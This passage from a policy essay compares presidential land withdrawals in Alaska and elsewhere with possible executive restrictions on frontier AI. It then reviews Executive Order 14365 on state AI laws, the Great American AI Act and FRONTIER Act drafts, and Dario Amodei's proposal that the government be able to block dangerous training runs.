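In 1979 the House passed another strong bill, by 360–65. The Senate later passed a weaker version, 78–14, and the two chambers were still bargaining when Ronald Reagan won the 1980 election and Republicans took the Senate. The House accepted the Senate's bill rather than wait for a less friendly Congress. Carter signed the Alaska National Interest Lands Conservation Act on December 2, 1980, seven weeks before he left office.

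The 1980 law rescinded Carter's monuments but put more than 100 million acres, including much of the same land, into parks, refuges and other protected areas. It also limited later Presidents. If the executive withdraws more than 5,000 acres of Alaska's public land in total, the withdrawal ends after a year unless Congress approves it by joint resolution.

Carter's monuments changed who gained from delay. Before December 1978, opponents of protection could stall until the existing restrictions expired and the land reopened. Afterward, the land stayed closed until Congress passed a law, so Alaska and the mining companies needed a bill as much as the conservationists did. But the bargaining began before Carter acted. Congress had committed itself to deciding the land's status seven years earlier, the House had passed a bill, and a national campaign had built support for it. Carter kept a deal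 from collapsing, which is easier than getting Congress to start negotiating one.

### A holding measure for AI

A President could present an AI restriction as a temporary measure to prevent harm until Congress decides on permanent rules. Taft took this approach when he closed oil land in September 1909. In January 1910 he told Congress that his authority was unclear and asked for a statute, and that June Congress gave Presidents an express power to withdraw public land.

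The case for doing the same with AI starts with the speed of the technology. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wrote in June that "AI is advancing at a lightning pace" while legislation "moves very slowly". Until rules are in place, a developer that wants none gains from every month of delay. Under an executive restriction, the same developer would have a reason to ask Congress for a statute with known tests and deadlines, as Alaska's mining companies had a reason to want a land bill.

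Even people who dislike a restriction may conclude that Congress should replace it. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI criticizes the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic as heavy-handed, based on doubtful authority, and lacking due process, and concludes that a federal statute is urgent. But the letter does not seem to have started the work in Congress. The main House proposal came out of months of earlier negotiation, and its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, said that the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had persuaded her to support it.

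One objection is that Congress may respond by banning further executive action. It did so in both Wyoming and Alaska, though each ban covered one state and came in a law that protected most of the disputed land. A supporter of AI restrictions might gladly give up a doubtful executive power in exchange for a strong statute. A worse outcome would be for Congress to repeal an implied power everywhere, as it did in 1976. If a President stretched the Defense Production Act to halt a training run, Congress could narrow the Act for all purposes, including the reporting duties that have a firmer legal basis.

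A holding measure may also make Congress less likely to act, because the danger seems to be under control. Lamar noted that Congress sometimes followed up a temporary withdrawal, as when officials closed the land at Wind Cave in South Dakota in 1900 and Congress made it a park in 1903. Usually, though, Congress never passed a law about the land. That did little harm because the land stayed closed until someone revoked the order, whereas an AI restriction that lapsed would leave no protection.

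An end date would keep Congress from forgetting the restriction, but it would help whichever side wanted it to expire. The 1978 deadline helped Gravel, and Carter regained the advantage only because the Antiquities Act let him replace an expiring closure with one that had no end date. A 90-day halt to a training run would resemble the expiring closures. The developer could wait, and its allies in Congress would only have to prevent a vote for three months.

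A license requirement for exporting model weights would give a President more leverage because it can continue indefinitely. While in force, it would hurt developers' foreign business, which would give them a reason to bargain. Of the measures a President could defend in court, this one comes closest to what Carter did in Alaska. But it would push companies to seek clearer export rules more than rules on training.

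### Preemption and Executive Order 14365

President Trump has already tried to use executive action to push Congress to act on AI, though he aimed to limit regulation by the states. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in a large budget bill. Amodei argued at the time that ten years was far too long given the pace of the technology, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The ban would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing", in Bullock's words. The Senate voted 99–1 on July 1 to remove the ban from the bill. Later that year, Republican leaders tried and failed to put a similar ban into the annual defense bill.

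Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. He told the Commerce Department to list the state AI laws it considered most burdensome and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. He also asked his advisers to draft a bill that would preempt state laws that conflicted with federal policy. The order could not cancel any state law by itself.

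Like Roosevelt in 1943, Trump acted after Congress had refused what he wanted. Roosevelt's proclamation closed the valley at once because the Antiquities Act gave it legal force, whereas Trump could only sue states and threaten to withhold grants. His order changed little in practice, which gave Congress little reason to respond. A year later, Congress had still not passed a preemption law, and Illinois had joined California and New York in regulating frontier developers and had required outside audits.

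### Frontier AI bills in late 2026

Members of both chambers have introduced dozens of AI bills, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). The bills differ on whether the government should restrain AI at all. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September. The free-market R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) describes it as a plan for comprehensive government control of advanced computing. The SANDBOX Act would instead let companies seek relief from existing federal rules. The liberal Center for American Progress argues in *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* that the bill would allow deregulation far beyond AI under the guise of promoting innovation.

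The most developed compromise is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It would require the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits. It would also give the government's AI testing center $100 million a year and the power to write rules. In exchange, for three years it would override state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models.

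Bullock calls the draft the best federal framework so far but opposes it as written, because courts would probably read the preemption clause to cover much more than the three state laws it would replace. It is also unclear how the audits would be enforced. A developer could hire an auditor, hand over its records and then perhaps ignore the advice.

On July 23 Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced the frontier provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026). Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill's duties vary with the size of the developer and that it would set uniform national standards for audits, incident reports and risk assessments. The duties are close to those in the 2023 reporting rule, with audits added.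 Passing the bill would confirm the mildest kind of executive restriction, but a President who wanted to halt a training run would still need another source of authority.

Amodei has asked for that authority. In June he proposed modeling AI regulation on the Federal Aviation Administration, which tests aircraft before they can carry passengers. He opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he outlined a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. The government could block a dangerous training run, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

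Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposal met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that a leading company would shape the rules to protect itself from competitors. Testing and embedded evaluators do cost a small developer proportionally more than a large one. But the waiting period would most affect the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic, and Congress could exempt smaller developers, as the FRONTIER Act partly does. Saunders (2026) recounts in *AIPolitics 29* that Sacks had answered an earlier appeal from Amodei in September by telling the frontier companies to go ahead and slow down without anyone's permission. The main reason for a law, which Sacks did not address, is that a company that slows down alone may lose its lead to one that does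 not.

House Speaker Mike Johnson took a similar line that weekend, saying that the companies, not Congress, were responsible for making AI safe. The Congress elected in November may be more willing to regulate. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) writes for the libertarian Cato Institute that the new Congress's members want heavy-handed rules but will have to get them past a President who prefers light regulation. Carter wanted a strong law for Alaska and used the monuments to keep Congress working on it, but a President who would veto a strong AI law has no reason to impose a restriction to get one.
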